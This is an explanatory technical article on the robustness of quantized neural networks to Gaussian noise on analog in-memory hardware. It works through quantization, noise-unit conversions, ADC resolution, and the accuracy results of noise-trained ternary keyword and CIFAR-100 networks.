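# Robustness of quantized neural networks to Gaussian noise in weights, activations and multiply-accumulate results

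## Quantized networks and the points where analog hardware adds noise

In a quantized neural network, the weights (stored numbers that training adjusts) and activations (numbers passed from one layer to the next) can take only a few evenly spaced values. For example, each weight might be −1, 0 or +1, and each activation might be one of eight or sixteen values. Standard networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are precise enough to treat as continuous. Quantization saves memory and simplifies the arithmetic. It also suits analog hardware, which represents numbers as voltages, currents or charges and, at low precision, can multiply and add with less energy than digital logic.

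In analog hardware, however, a voltage or conductance always differs a little from its intended value. The difference is often roughly Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a width given by the standard deviation σ. Robustness studies measure how large σ can grow, relative to the spacing of the permitted values, before the network's accuracy falls. Verhoef, Laubeuf and colleagues took this approach in *FQ-Conv* (2019). They trained small networks to recognize spoken keywords and classify images, then added Gaussian noise to the weights, activations and multiply-accumulate results. Accuracy fell only slightly under light noise but a great deal under heavy noise, and training with noise recovered much of the loss.

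### A layer as sums on a grid

Most of the work in a network is multiplying and adding. To produce one output, a layer multiplies each incoming activation aᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the products:

y = Σ wᵢaᵢ

Each such step is a multiply-accumulate (MAC) operation, and the finished sum is the MAC result. *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference* (Murmann, 2021) gives the example of a filter of 3 × 3 pixels across 128 channels, which sums 1,152 products per output. Most sums in the keyword network of Verhoef and colleagues are shorter, with 135 products (45 channels × 3 time steps). That network has about 50,000 weights and performs 3.5 million MAC operations per one-second audio clip.

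To put weights and activations on a grid, Verhoef and colleagues use the rule

quantize(x) = round(clip(x, b, 1) × n) / n

The clip function replaces anything below b with b and anything above 1 with 1. Multiplying by n turns the permitted values into whole numbers, rounding picks the nearest one, and dividing by n returns the result to the original scale. The lower bound b is −1 for weights and 0 for activations after a ReLU (rectified linear unit, which sets negative numbers to zero). The number of positive levels is n = 2^(bits−1) − 1, where bits is the bit width.

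Real weights and activations do not fit neatly between −1 and 1, so each quantizer also has a scale:

Q(x) = e^s × quantize(x / e^s)

Training adjusts s along with the weights. Each layer has one s for its weights and another for its activations. The exponential keeps the scale positive, because a negative scale could flip the signs of the weights and make training unstable. Neighbouring values on the resulting grid are e^s / n apart. Verhoef and colleagues state their noise in units of this distance, which is called the quantization step or least significant bit (LSB).

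| Bits | n | Levels with b = −1 | Levels with b = 0 | Step as a share of e^s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 15 | 8 | 1/7 |
| 5 | 15 | 31 | 16 | 1/15 |
| 8 | 127 | 255 | 128 | 1/127 |

With two bits, n is 1 and the weights are ternary, with values −1, 0 or +1 times the common scale. If the scale e^s is 0.5, a weight of 0.31 becomes 0.5, a weight of 0.2 becomes 0, and a weight of −0.9 becomes −0.5. The step between levels is as large as the largest quantized weight. Four-bit activations after a ReLU have eight levels, 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, times their scale. Four bits could label sixteen levels, but this rule reserves half of them for negative numbers, which a ReLU never produces. With a scale of 2, an activation of 1.3 rounds to 5/7 of the scale, or 1.43.

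Rounding shifts a value by at most half a step. A wider range clips fewer large values but makes the step larger, which increases the rounding error. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (Wang, Borras and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off for uniform quantizers in general. Here s is the logarithm of the range, but much of the literature writes the same quantizer with the step as the parameter and uses s for the step.

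Because both grids are evenly spaced, the scales can come out of the sum:

Σ Q(wᵢ)Q(aᵢ) = (scale of w × scale of a) / (n of w × n of a) × Σ (integer weight × integer activation)

The sum itself then uses only integer arithmetic, and with ternary weights it needs no multiplication. For example, integer weights of +1, 0, −1 and +1 with activation levels 5, 3, 2 and 7 give 5 − 2 + 7 = 10. In the keyword network, a sum of 135 such products could in principle fall anywhere between −945 and 945, and a further quantizer then maps it to one of the eight levels that the next layer accepts. Verhoef and colleagues also use this output quantizer to replace two operations that usually follow the sum at higher precision. Its lower bound of 0 acts as the ReLU, and its learned scale absorbs the scaling of batch normalization, a standard step that keeps activations in a steady range.

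### Training with a rounding function in the way

Rounding the weights of a finished network reduces accuracy, especially at very low bit widths. Quantization-aware training avoids much of this loss by rounding during training. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*. In the forward pass, the calculation from input to output, the software uses quantized weights and activations, but it applies each update to a full-precision master copy of the weights. If the software rounded a ternary weight immediately after each update, a correction of 0.001 would be lost. In the master copy, such corrections accumulate until the weight crosses the midpoint between two levels and its quantized value changes.

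Rounding makes the corrections hard to compute. Training needs the gradient, which measures how the network's error changes when a weight changes slightly. But rounding is a step function, whose slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. The gradient would therefore be zero almost everywhere, and the weights would never change. The common remedy is the straight-through estimator. The forward pass still rounds, but the backward pass, which computes the gradients, treats rounding as the identity function, with slope one. In the form that Song and colleagues give, values outside the clipping range receive no gradient.

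Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*. They credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and applied it to units that output only 0 or 1. They noted that the estimate is biased. It has the right sign for a single layer of units, but even that isn't guaranteed when the gradient passes through several layers. The estimator still gave the lowest test error of the methods they compared on handwritten digits.

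*Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) contains a proof that rounding, averaged over uniform random noise exactly one step wide, equals the identity. For example, 4.3 plus a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 rounds to 4 with probability 0.7 and to 5 with probability 0.3, so the average is 4.3. Rounding averaged over this noise therefore has a true slope of one, which partly justifies the straight-through estimator's use of that slope. The proof covers only this uniform distribution and does not carry over exactly to Gaussian noise.

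The same device lets training adjust the scale. For a value inside the range, the derivative of Q(x) with respect to s is Q(x) − x, the rounding error. For a value clipped at the top, it is e^s. Rounding errors and clipped values therefore both affect the learned range, and training can balance a wide range against a fine step. Very coarse grids still need care. Verhoef and colleagues lower the bit width in stages, and in their test, going directly from full precision to two bits left an image classifier at chance level.

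### One sum through an analog array

In analog in-memory computing, the memory cells that store the weights also do the multiplying. Each cell is a resistor with adjustable conductance, placed at a crossing in a grid of wires. Such an array would compute the sum above, with weights +1, 0, −1 and +1 and activation levels 5, 3, 2 and 7, as follows.

A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) on each row turns the activation level into a voltage, say 0.1 volt per level, so that the four rows carry 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7 volts. Some designs vary the length of a pulse instead. Because a conductance cannot be negative, *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2019) stores each weight as the difference between two cells in neighbouring columns. For a weight of +1, the first cell is on and the second is off. For −1 it is the reverse,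 and for 0 both are off. By Ohm's law, each cell passes a current equal to voltage times conductance. If an "on" cell has a conductance of 100 microsiemens, the first row sends 50 microamperes into the plus column and the fourth row sends 70, while the third row sends 20 into the minus column. By Kirchhoff's law, currents that meet on a wire add up, so the two columns carry 120 and 20 microamperes. The difference is 100 microamperes, which represents a MAC result of 10 at 10 microamperes per unit. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) converts this difference to a level on the output grid, which is level 3 if training has set the output step to three units.

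Analog arrays are attractive because the weights never move and the addition takes place on a wire. According to Murmann, reading one byte from a small digital memory takes about one picojoule, more than ten times the energy of a 16-bit MAC operation. But analog arrays need converters, and *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes an "ADC wall", where conversion takes more energy and chip area than the analog computation it serves. Hardware designers therefore prefer coarse ADCs, which quantize the sums whether or not the network's designer wanted that.

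Coarse weights are less necessary. Verhoef and colleagues point out that a memory device can hold only a limited number of conductances. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, stress that in many memory materials the conductance is effectively continuous, so the stored weights are not quantized. Both statements can be true if the limit comes from error, because a cell can then take any value but neighbouring values become hard to tell apart.

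Noise can enter at each stage of this path. Verhoef and colleagues match noise on the weights to the memory cells, noise on the activations to the DACs, and noise on the MAC results to the ADCs. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, divide the errors of an analog array into the same stages. Written out, the noisy sum is

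y = Σ (wᵢ + δwᵢ)(aᵢ + δaᵢ) + δy

where each δ is a Gaussian random number whose standard deviation is some percentage of the quantization step of the quantity it disturbs. For the sums, Verhoef and colleagues do not spell out which step they mean. The natural reading is the step of the output grid, since that is what the ADC has to resolve.

The effect of noise depends on where it enters the computation. A zero activation cancels the noise of the weight it multiplies, and a zero weight does the same to activation noise. One DAC drives a whole row, so its error reaches every column the row crosses. MAC noise enters once, after the addition, however many products the sum contains. If a matrix is too large for one array, however, designers split it into tiles, and converter noise enters each time a tile's partial sum passes through an ADC.

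Matching noise terms to components is a simplification. Rasch and colleagues also model voltage losses along the wires, which depend on the inputs and are not independent Gaussian errors. They also model conductances that drift for months after programming. Papers also use the word "noise" differently. In *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), "DAC-ADC noise" means the converters' rounding. *FQ-Conv* includes that rounding in the network and adds Gaussian noise on top of it.

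### Errors that stay and errors that change

Noise in a memory cell has two different time scales. When the chip writes a weight, the cell ends up near the target conductance, and the difference, called programming error, stays. More rounds of fine-tuning bring the cell closer to the target but use more energy during set-up. Read noise comes from thermal and flicker noise. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) defines it as noise that gives a conductance a different value each time the network runs.

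The difference between read noise and programming error matters most when a network uses the same weights many times for one input, as when a filter slides across an image. Read noise changes with each use and can partly average out, while programming error stays the same. In the eleven networks that Rasch and colleagues simulated, an array performed on average between 17 and 1,285 multiplications per input, depending on the network. When they scaled up each type of error until it caused the same average error in the multiplications, programming error reduced accuracy slightly more. Repeating a multiplication and averaging the results reduces read noise but takes more time and energy, whereas reducing programming error requires using more cells per weight or writing the weights more carefully.

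Programming error varies randomly between chips but stays constant on any one chip, and researchers disagree about how to handle it. Ulmann and colleagues conclude that a network needs at least some fine-tuning on the individual system that will run it. Rasch and colleagues consider this too slow and costly for wide use and prefer to train once, with simulated noise, for a whole family of chips. Verhoef and colleagues average their results over ten runs through the test set with different noise, but do not specify whether the weight noise stays fixed within a run, as programming error would, or changes with every multiplication. Their weight-noise percentages therefore cannot be matched to one physical source without a further assumption.

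Rounding error, unlike analog noise, is deterministic. The same weight always rounds to the same level, and training can adapt to that. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that a network trained only for low digital precision is not necessarily suited to analog hardware. The noise considered here is also random rather than chosen by an attacker, which separates this subject from the larger literature on quantization and adversarial inputs.

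Ordinary training already contains some randomness. Dropout, a common technique against overfitting, multiplies activations by random zeros and ones. Batch normalization rescales each value by the mean and standard deviation of a small batch of examples, so the result depends slightly on which other examples are in the batch. After training, this randomness disappears because dropout is off and batch normalization uses fixed averages from the whole training set. Verhoef and colleagues emphasize that the noise in an analog circuit remains when the network is in use. Good accuracy after training with dropout is therefore no evidence that a network will tolerate analog noise.

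## What noise of a given fraction of a quantization step does to a computation

With noise of 10% of a step, an ADC still returns the correct code about 92% of the time. But a sum over 135 weights that each carry this noise is typically off by nearly four units, where one unit is one weight step times one activation step. Both figures take only a short calculation once the noise is expressed in steps, but many papers state it in other units.

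### Converting other units into steps

Studies of memory devices usually give noise as a fraction of the largest weight or the largest conductance. The largest quantized weight is n steps from zero, so multiplying this fraction by n gives the noise in steps. Noise of 4% of the largest weight is 0.04 step for ternary weights (n = 1), 0.28 step at four bits (n = 7) and about 5 steps at eight bits (n = 127). The physical error is the same in all three cases, and so is its effect on the sum relative to the largest weight. The noise in steps therefore doesn't determine which bit width is best for a noisy network.

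The reference value also varies between papers. *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* (Xiao, Feinberg and colleagues, 2021) perturbs every memory cell by a fraction of the largest conductance. If a weight is the difference between two cells with independent errors of the same size, its error is √2 times as large, so 4% per cell becomes 5.7% per weight. *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (Garg, Lou and colleagues, 2021) states weight noise relative to the whole range from the most negative to the most positive weight. On a symmetric grid this range is 2n steps, so a given percentage is twice as many steps of noise as it would be relative to the largest weight.

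ADC noise is usually expressed in quantization steps. *ADC Input Noise*, a guide from the chip maker Analog Devices, describes the usual measurement, in which engineers hold the input constant, record many output codes and take the standard deviation of their histogram. They often multiply this figure by 6.6 to get a peak-to-peak value. *Adaptive Block Floating-Point for Analog Deep Learning Hardware* (2022) instead models the error of an analog sum as uniform over a range k steps wide, so one step of noise (k = 1) has a standard deviation of 29% of a step.

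| Noise as published | σ in steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share r of the largest weight | r × n | 4% at four bits: 0.28 |
| Share r of the full weight range | r × 2n | 4% at four bits: 0.56 |
| Uniform error k steps wide | k / √12 | k = 1: 0.29 |
| Peak-to-peak value of p steps | p / 6.6 | p = 1: 0.15 |
| Loss of b effective bits in an ADC | √((4^b − 1) / 12) | b = 1: 0.50 |

The last row comes from the effective-bits formula derived below.

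### Noise added before rounding

Noise at the input of an ADC adds to the signal before the converter rounds it. In an ideal converter, the output code changes at an exact input voltage. Noise widens this threshold into a transition region, where the same voltage can give either of two neighbouring codes.

How often the code changes depends on where the value lies in its bin, the one-step-wide interval that rounds to the same level. Suppose the value is equally likely to lie anywhere in the bin, and the noise happens to be +0.2 step. Values in the top fifth of the bin then cross into the next one, so the chance of a change is 0.2. In general it equals the size of the noise, up to one step, beyond which the code always changes. Averaging over all possible noise values ε gives

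P(code changes) = E[min(|ε|, 1)]

where E denotes the average and ε is in steps. For Gaussian noise well below one step this is close to 0.8σ, because the average size of a Gaussian error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation.

The loss of resolution follows from the variance of the error. Rounding error spreads evenly between −½ and ½ step, and the average of its square over that interval is 1/12. If the original value is equally likely to lie anywhere in its bin, so is the noisy value, however large the noise happened to be. The rounding error is therefore independent of the noise, and the two variances add to 1/12 + σ². One extra bit halves the step and divides the variance of the rounding error by four, so a variance that is r times larger costs ½ log₂ r bits:

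bits lost = ½ log₂((1/12 + σ²) / (1/12)) = ½ log₂(1 + 12σ²)

| σ (% of a step) | Chance that the code changes | Typical change in the code (root mean square, steps) | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 20% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.08 | 1.85 |
| 150 | 74% | 1.55 | 2.40 |

Noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 29% of a quantization step equals the RMS rounding error and reduces the effective resolution by half a bit. The loss is small when σ is lower, because rounding error dominates. Above that level, each doubling of the noise removes nearly one more bit. For example, a 4-bit ADC with σ at 50% of a step has three effective bits.

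Data sheets use similar terms for different quantities. Analog Devices distinguishes the effective number of bits, which counts noise, rounding error and distortion together, from "effective resolution", which compares the full range with the noise alone. For a four-bit ADC with noise of 25% of a step, the formula above gives 3.6 effective bits. The effective resolution would be six bits, two more than the converter has, because it leaves out rounding error. Noise-free code resolution, which is based on the peak-to-peak noise, would be 3.3 bits.

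*NANQ* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum of variances for weights stored in a flash-memory chip. Finer steps shrink only the rounding term, so the noise sets a floor on the total error. This sum treats rounding as an error because it compares the stored weights with those of a continuous-weight network. After quantization-aware training, however, the quantized levels are the intended weights, and only the noise variance σ² counts as a disturbance. The bits-lost formula therefore measures resolution and does not directly predict how much accuracy a trained ternary network will lose.

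Garg and colleagues tested whether noise and rounding error of equal variance reduce accuracy equally. They simulated thermal noise in ResNet-50, a large image classifier, and calculated for each layer the number of bits at which rounding error would have the same variance. They then removed the noise and ran each layer at that precision. At an average of 4.8 bits, the two versions reached 73.2% and 73.1% accuracy, compared with 75.5% without noise. At 3.8 bits, accuracy was 66.4% with noise and 61.7% with rounding, while at 3.2 bits rounding gave the higher accuracy. Variance therefore predicts the loss of accuracy well at moderate precision, but only roughly near the precision of ternary networks.

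The assumption that values spread evenly across their bins also has exceptions. With ternary weights and whole-number activation levels, an exact sum is always a whole number of units. If the output step is three units, no exact sum lies closer than half a unit to a boundary. MAC noise of 5% of a step would then change only about 0.03% of the codes, instead of the 4% expected from an even spread. Noise of 25% of a step would change 18% instead of 20%, so the advantage nearly vanishes. The advantage also depends on noiseless weights, since even small weight errors move the sums off whole numbers. The ReLU provides a more durable exception, because a sum far below zero gives level 0 with or without noise, and a sum far above the top level stays at the top.

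### Noise inside the sum

Noise on weights and activations arises after those values have been rounded, so no rounding stands between it and the sum. The noisy product of one weight and one activation is

(w + δw)(a + δa) = wa + a·δw + w·δa + δw·δa

The activation multiplies the weight's error, and the weight multiplies the activation's error. If all errors are independent and average zero, their variances add over the N products:

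error variance = σw² Σa² + σa² Σw² + N σw² σa² + σMAC²

All terms must be in the same units. With whole-number weights and activation levels, one weight step and one activation step both equal 1. MAC noise must be converted because its percentage refers to the output step, which may span several units. The term N σw² σa² comes from products of a weight error and an activation error, and is small whenever both noise levels are well below one step. *Fundamental Limits on the Precision of In-memory Architectures* (Gonugondla, Sakr and colleagues, 2020) uses the same expansion for rounding errors, with one twelfth of the squared step in place of each σ², and drops this cross term.

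Take a layer like those in the keyword network of Verhoef and colleagues, with 135 inputs per sum. Assume for illustration that 90 of the ternary weights are nonzero and that the activation levels, which run from 0 to 7, have a mean square of 10. Then Σa² is 1,350 and Σw² is 90. At σ = 10% for both, the contributions are:

- weight noise: √(0.01 × 1,350) = 3.7 units
- activation noise: √(0.01 × 90) = 0.95 units
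- cross term: √(135 × 0.0001) = 0.12 units

If the signs of the weights are random, the sum has a typical size of √(90 × 10) = 30 units, so weight noise alone changes it by about 12%.

The same percentage of noise therefore affects weights and activations differently, because one step is the full size of a ternary weight but only a seventh of the range of a four-bit activation. Zero weights make weight noise worse, because they add noise but no signal. Xiao and colleagues point out that in many memory devices the error grows with conductance. If cells that are off had no error at all, only the 90 nonzero weights would contribute noise, and weight noise would fall from 3.7 to 3.0 units.

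The effect of MAC noise depends on the output step. Suppose the step is 6 units, so that the seven positive levels reach 42, or 1.4 times the typical sum. The next layer's activations then have a mean square of about 9, close to the 10 assumed for this layer, and MAC noise of 50% of a step is 3 units. Verhoef and colleagues tested five combinations of noise levels, each with a MAC percentage five times that of the weights and activations. In this example layer, those combinations produce the following errors.

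| σ on weights and activations | σ on MAC results | Weight error (units) | Activation error (units) | MAC error (units) | Total (units) | Total (output steps) | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 35.9 dB |
| 5% | 25% | 1.8 | 0.47 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.40 | 21.9 dB |
| 10% | 50% | 3.7 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 0.81 | 15.9 dB |
| 20% | 100% | 7.3 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 1.61 | 9.8 dB |
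| 30% | 150% | 11.0 | 2.8 | 9.0 | 14.5 | 2.42 | 6.3 dB |

In this layer, weight noise causes the most error in every row, even though its percentage is only a fifth of the MAC percentage. The order would reverse if the output step were larger than about 7.3 units.

The signal-to-noise ratio in the last column is the variance of the sum divided by the variance of its error, in decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm). Each extra bit of resolution adds about 6 dB. *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications* (Gonugondla, Sakr and colleagues, 2020) reports that common image classifiers rounded after training need between 10 and 40 dB, depending on the layer, to stay within one percentage point of their full-precision accuracy. For networks quantized during training, the paper gives about 24 dB, or four bits, as generally sufficient. The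 example layer exceeds 24 dB only in the first row and comes close in the second. Because the requirement varies so widely between layers, no single threshold can predict where a given network will fail.

The range of the ADC matters because it sets the size of the output step. If the seven levels had to cover the largest possible sum of 945 units, they would be 135 units apart, and nearly every sum would round to zero. Noise of 50% of that step would be 67 units, more than twice the signal. Gonugondla and colleagues therefore recommend clipping. In their simulations with seven-bit weights and activations, an ADC limited to four standard deviations of the sum needed 8 bits, while one that kept every bit of the largest possible result needed 16 to 20.

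Splitting a sum between several arrays also changes how much error the converter contributes. *Analog/Mixed-Signal Hardware Error Modeling for Deep Learning Inference* (Rekhi, Zimmer and colleagues, 2019) expresses all errors of an analog unit as an effective number of bits and adds the resulting variance once per conversion. The converter covers the full range of each partial sum, so its step is proportional to the number of products in that sum. If three arrays handle 45 products each instead of one array handling 135, each conversion has a ninth of the error variance and the three together have a third, but this takes three times as many conversions.

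### When a longer sum averages noise out

Independent errors partly cancel, so the error of a sum grows only as the square root of the number of products. The relative error therefore falls if the signal grows faster than that. If all 90 nonzero weights of the example were positive and the mean activation were 2.5, the sum would be 225 units and the weight error would still be 3.7, or less than 2% of the sum. Twice as many inputs would double the sum but raise the error by only 41%.

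When the products have random signs, however, the signal, like the noise, grows as the square root of the number of inputs. Weight noise in the example is 12% of the typical sum at 135 inputs, and would still be 12% at 1,152 inputs with the same share of zeros. Both variances in the formula of Gonugondla and colleagues are likewise proportional to N. Longer sums therefore reduce relative noise when many inputs shift the sum in the same direction, but not when large positive and negative parts nearly cancel.

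Averaging also requires the errors to differ from one input to the next. *Improving Analog Neural Network Robustness*, which studies noise in electronic and optical networks, lists variations in temperature, supply voltage or a common laser source as causes of noise that all neurons in a layer share.

*Improving Analog Neural Network Robustness* (2024) calls such noise correlated. According to the theory in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks* (Semenova, Larger and Brunner, 2021), independent noise adds variance to the next layer in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, while shared noise adds it in proportion to the square of their sum. If all 135 activations in the example shift together by 10% of a step, the error is 0.1 × Σw. This is zero with 45 positive and 45 negative weights, 3 units with 60 positive and 30 negative, and 9 units with 90 positive.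 Independent noise gives a typical error of 0.95 units in all three cases. *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* (2019) concluded that averaging cannot curb correlated noise. This is true when all the connections have the same sign, but balanced positive and negative weights can cancel much of it.

Averaging over time follows a similar rule. Some chips send an activation into the array one bit at a time and add the partial results with weights of 4, 2 and 1, so read noise partly cancels between the three passes. If every pass has the same signal and noise amplitudes, the signal-to-noise amplitude ratio improves by a factor of 7/√21, about 1.5. Xiao and colleagues give √3 as the upper limit as the number of bits grows, and note that this method does not reduce programming error. According to Analog Devices, averaging four ADC readings of a constant input gains one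 bit of resolution, but only if the noise is large enough to change the output code, because averaging identical codes returns the same code.

### What the next rounding does to the error

When the ADC rounds the noisy sum, the error disappears if the sum stays in its bin, but even a tiny error becomes a full step if the sum crosses a boundary. Xiao and colleagues write that errors below one ADC step can be suppressed, which is true of most individual sums when the noise is small. But if the sums are spread evenly across their bins, rounding doesn't change the average size of the error. At σ = 5% of a step, for example, rounding leaves 96% of the codes intact and shifts 4% by a full step, which raises the root mean square error from 0.05 to 0.20 step.

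*Defensive Quantization* (2019) reports that quantizing the activations reduced small adversarial perturbations but amplified those above a threshold. The net effect can be a reduction when many values lie close to a quantization level or outside the range. Random noise in an analog array may behave differently from an attacker's perturbation, so the same threshold cannot be assumed to apply.

The example layer shows how much error passes to the next layer. In the row with 10% noise on the weights, the total error is 0.81 output step. About 42% of the sums fall between zero and the top level, where noise can readily change the code. Their codes change by 0.90 step (root mean square), while most of the others stay at 0 or at the top level. Through 90 nonzero weights, these changes add an error of about 5.5 units to each sum in the next layer. That layer's own noise adds 4.8 units, and the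 two errors combine to about 7.4 units. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls from 15.9 to 12.2 dB after one more layer. This estimate treats the errors as independent and the weights as random, so a trained network may do better or worse.

Small errors pass through most layers almost linearly. Zhou, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Quantization for Deep Neural Network*, explain that a ReLU distorts noise only when the noise pushes a value across zero. For small errors, *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) expresses the output error as the sum of the noise entering at each point, multiplied by the network's sensitivity at that point. If every layer contributes an independent error of equal size at the output, the total grows as the square root of the number of layers.

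Semenova and colleagues found that noise stops accumulating in their networks of sigmoid neurons, whose output follows an S-shaped curve, when the curve's slope stays below one. Each layer multiplies the incoming noise variance by the square of that slope. This rule comes from a network in which every neuron takes the plain average of its inputs. In a quantized ReLU network, the variance multiplier also depends on the weights and the output step. For the example layer, it is 90 × 0.42 / 36, or about 1.05, so old errors persist at nearly constant strength while each layer adds new ones.

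An error in the network's output scores matters only if it changes which class has the highest score. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the smallest disturbance that does this has a squared length equal to half the squared gap between the two highest scores. Random noise usually has to be larger, because most of it is in directions that do not close the gap. The same noise can therefore change the prediction for an example with a small gap but not for one with a large gap, so the network's accuracy depends on how many test examples have small gaps.

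## How far accuracy falls with noise, and how much training recovers

Verhoef and colleagues found that two small ternary networks lose almost no accuracy when σ is 5% of a step for weights and activations and 25% for MAC results. At six times those noise levels, the networks misclassify most of their inputs, but versions trained with noise regain more than 80% of the lost accuracy. In simulations, 8-bit networks tolerate much less noise. In one simulation, ADC noise of about a quarter of a step cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 65.5% to 3.8%, even after training with noise. The two results are compatible because the steps differ in size and the 8-bit hardware multiplies some of its errors by thousands.

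### Two ternary networks at five noise levels

The keyword network assigns a one-second audio clip to one of twelve classes: ten words, silence, or anything else. Its seven quantized layers have ternary weights and 4-bit activations. The second network, a ResNet-32, sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 classes. It has 32 layers, with shortcuts that carry the input of some layers past them, and uses ternary weights and 5-bit activations. Judging by its filter counts, it has about 7 million weights, roughly 150 times as many as the keyword network.

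Verhoef and colleagues chose noise levels they considered physically plausible, but only measurements of real devices can confirm that they are. At each level, they averaged ten test runs, both for networks trained without noise and for those trained with it. Clean accuracy was 94.3% for keywords and 76.8% for images.

| σ on weights and activations | σ on MAC results | Keywords, trained without noise | Keywords, trained with noise | Recovered share | CIFAR-100, trained without noise | CIFAR-100, trained with noise | Recovered share |
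|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 94.3% | 94.4% | – | 76.9% | 77.0% | – |
| 5% | 25% | 94.2% | 94.6% | – | 76.6% | 76.9% | – |
| 10% | 50% | 93.1% | 94.0% | 75% | 73.8% | 75.4% | 53% |
| 20% | 100% | 79.7% | 91.6% | 82% | 65.1% | 72.5% | 63% |
| 30% | 150% | 38.8% | 87.7% | 88% | 34.8% | 69.2% | 82% |

The recovered share is the accuracy regained by training with noise, divided by the accuracy lost to noise when the network is trained without it. In the last row, noise lowers the keyword network's accuracy by 94.3 − 38.8 = 55.5 points, and training with noise regains 87.7 − 38.8 = 48.9 of them, or 88%. The share isn't meaningful for the first two rows because the losses are at most 0.2 points.

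Accuracy falls slowly at first and then steeply. The keyword network loses 1.1 points when noise rises from 5% to 10%, another 13.4 from 10% to 20%, and another 40.9 from 20% to 30%. In the example layer of the previous section, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 22 dB at 5% noise and 16 dB at 10%, so the losses begin somewhat below the 24 dB that Gonugondla and colleagues considered generally sufficient.

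The image network loses more accuracy than the keyword network at 10% noise (3.0 points against 1.2) but less at 30%. It gets 23% of its images wrong even without noise, so more of its images probably have a small gap between the two highest scores. On the other hand, its 5-bit activations have steps about half as large relative to their range, so the same percentage adds less noise on that scale. The experiment cannot separate these effects.

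Training can recover a large share of the lost accuracy and still leave a large loss. As the noise rises from 10% to 30% on the keyword task, the recovered share rises from 75% to 88%, but the unrecovered loss also rises, from 0.3 to 6.6 percentage points. At 30% noise, the noise-trained network makes more than twice as many errors as the clean one.

Designers may find it more useful to know how much extra noise the training makes tolerable. Linear interpolation between the tested settings gives the following limits for σ on weights and activations, with σ for MAC noise always five times as high.

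| Accepted loss | Keywords, trained without noise | Keywords, trained with noise | CIFAR-100, trained without noise | CIFAR-100, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9% | 13% | 6% | 9% |
| 5 points | 13% | 26% | 12% | 22% |

Training with noise raises the permissible noise by less than half if accuracy can drop by at most one point, and roughly doubles it if accuracy can drop by up to five points.

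### What the ternary experiment leaves open

Because the three noise levels always rise together, the results do not show which kind of noise causes the accuracy loss. Weight noise dominated in the example layer, but this depended on an assumed output step. A chip designer therefore cannot tell from these figures whether to spend money on better ADCs or on more careful programming of the memory cells.

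Other experiments have varied the noise sources separately. In *Approximate ADCs for In-Memory Computing* (2024), noise on the 7-bit weights of a convolutional network lowered accuracy from 93.05% to 91.84%, and replacing the ideal ADC with a realistic one lowered it further, to 91.50%. A small language model in *Making Analog Training Scale* (2026) was more sensitive to the resolution of its ADCs than to that of its DACs, but this comparison varied rounding and used a single random seed. *In-Memory ADC-Based Nonlinear Activation Quantization for Efficient In-Memory Computing* (2026) tests four networks with ADC errors alone. Inception-V3, an image classifier, lost slightly more accuracy than the others, which the paper attributes to noise accumulating over its greater depth.

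Verhoef and colleagues also report averages without a measure of spread. If the weight noise stays fixed during a pass, as programming error would, each pass represents one manufactured chip. An average of 87.7% could then come from ten similar chips or from nine good ones and one that hardly works. The finite test sets add uncertainty, with a standard error of roughly 0.3 points for keyword accuracy (about 6,500 clips) and roughly 0.4 points for CIFAR-100 accuracy (10,000 images). Repeating the test with new noise doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the clips and images stay the same. The slight improvements over clean accuracy in the first two rows may therefore be due to chance.

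Longer training could also explain those improvements, since the experiment has no control network that received the same extra training without noise. Successive rounds of training on the way to ternary weights had already raised the keyword network's accuracy from 94.3% to 94.97% at 3-bit weights, so changes of a few tenths of a point can occur without noise training. But extra training alone is very unlikely to explain a gain of 49 points at the highest noise level.

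A later experiment supports this. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, trained all their networks for 400 epochs, with or without noise. Training with noise still gave better accuracy under noise than ordinary training, 4-bit quantization-aware training or sharpness-aware minimization, which favours weights whose close neighbours also perform well.

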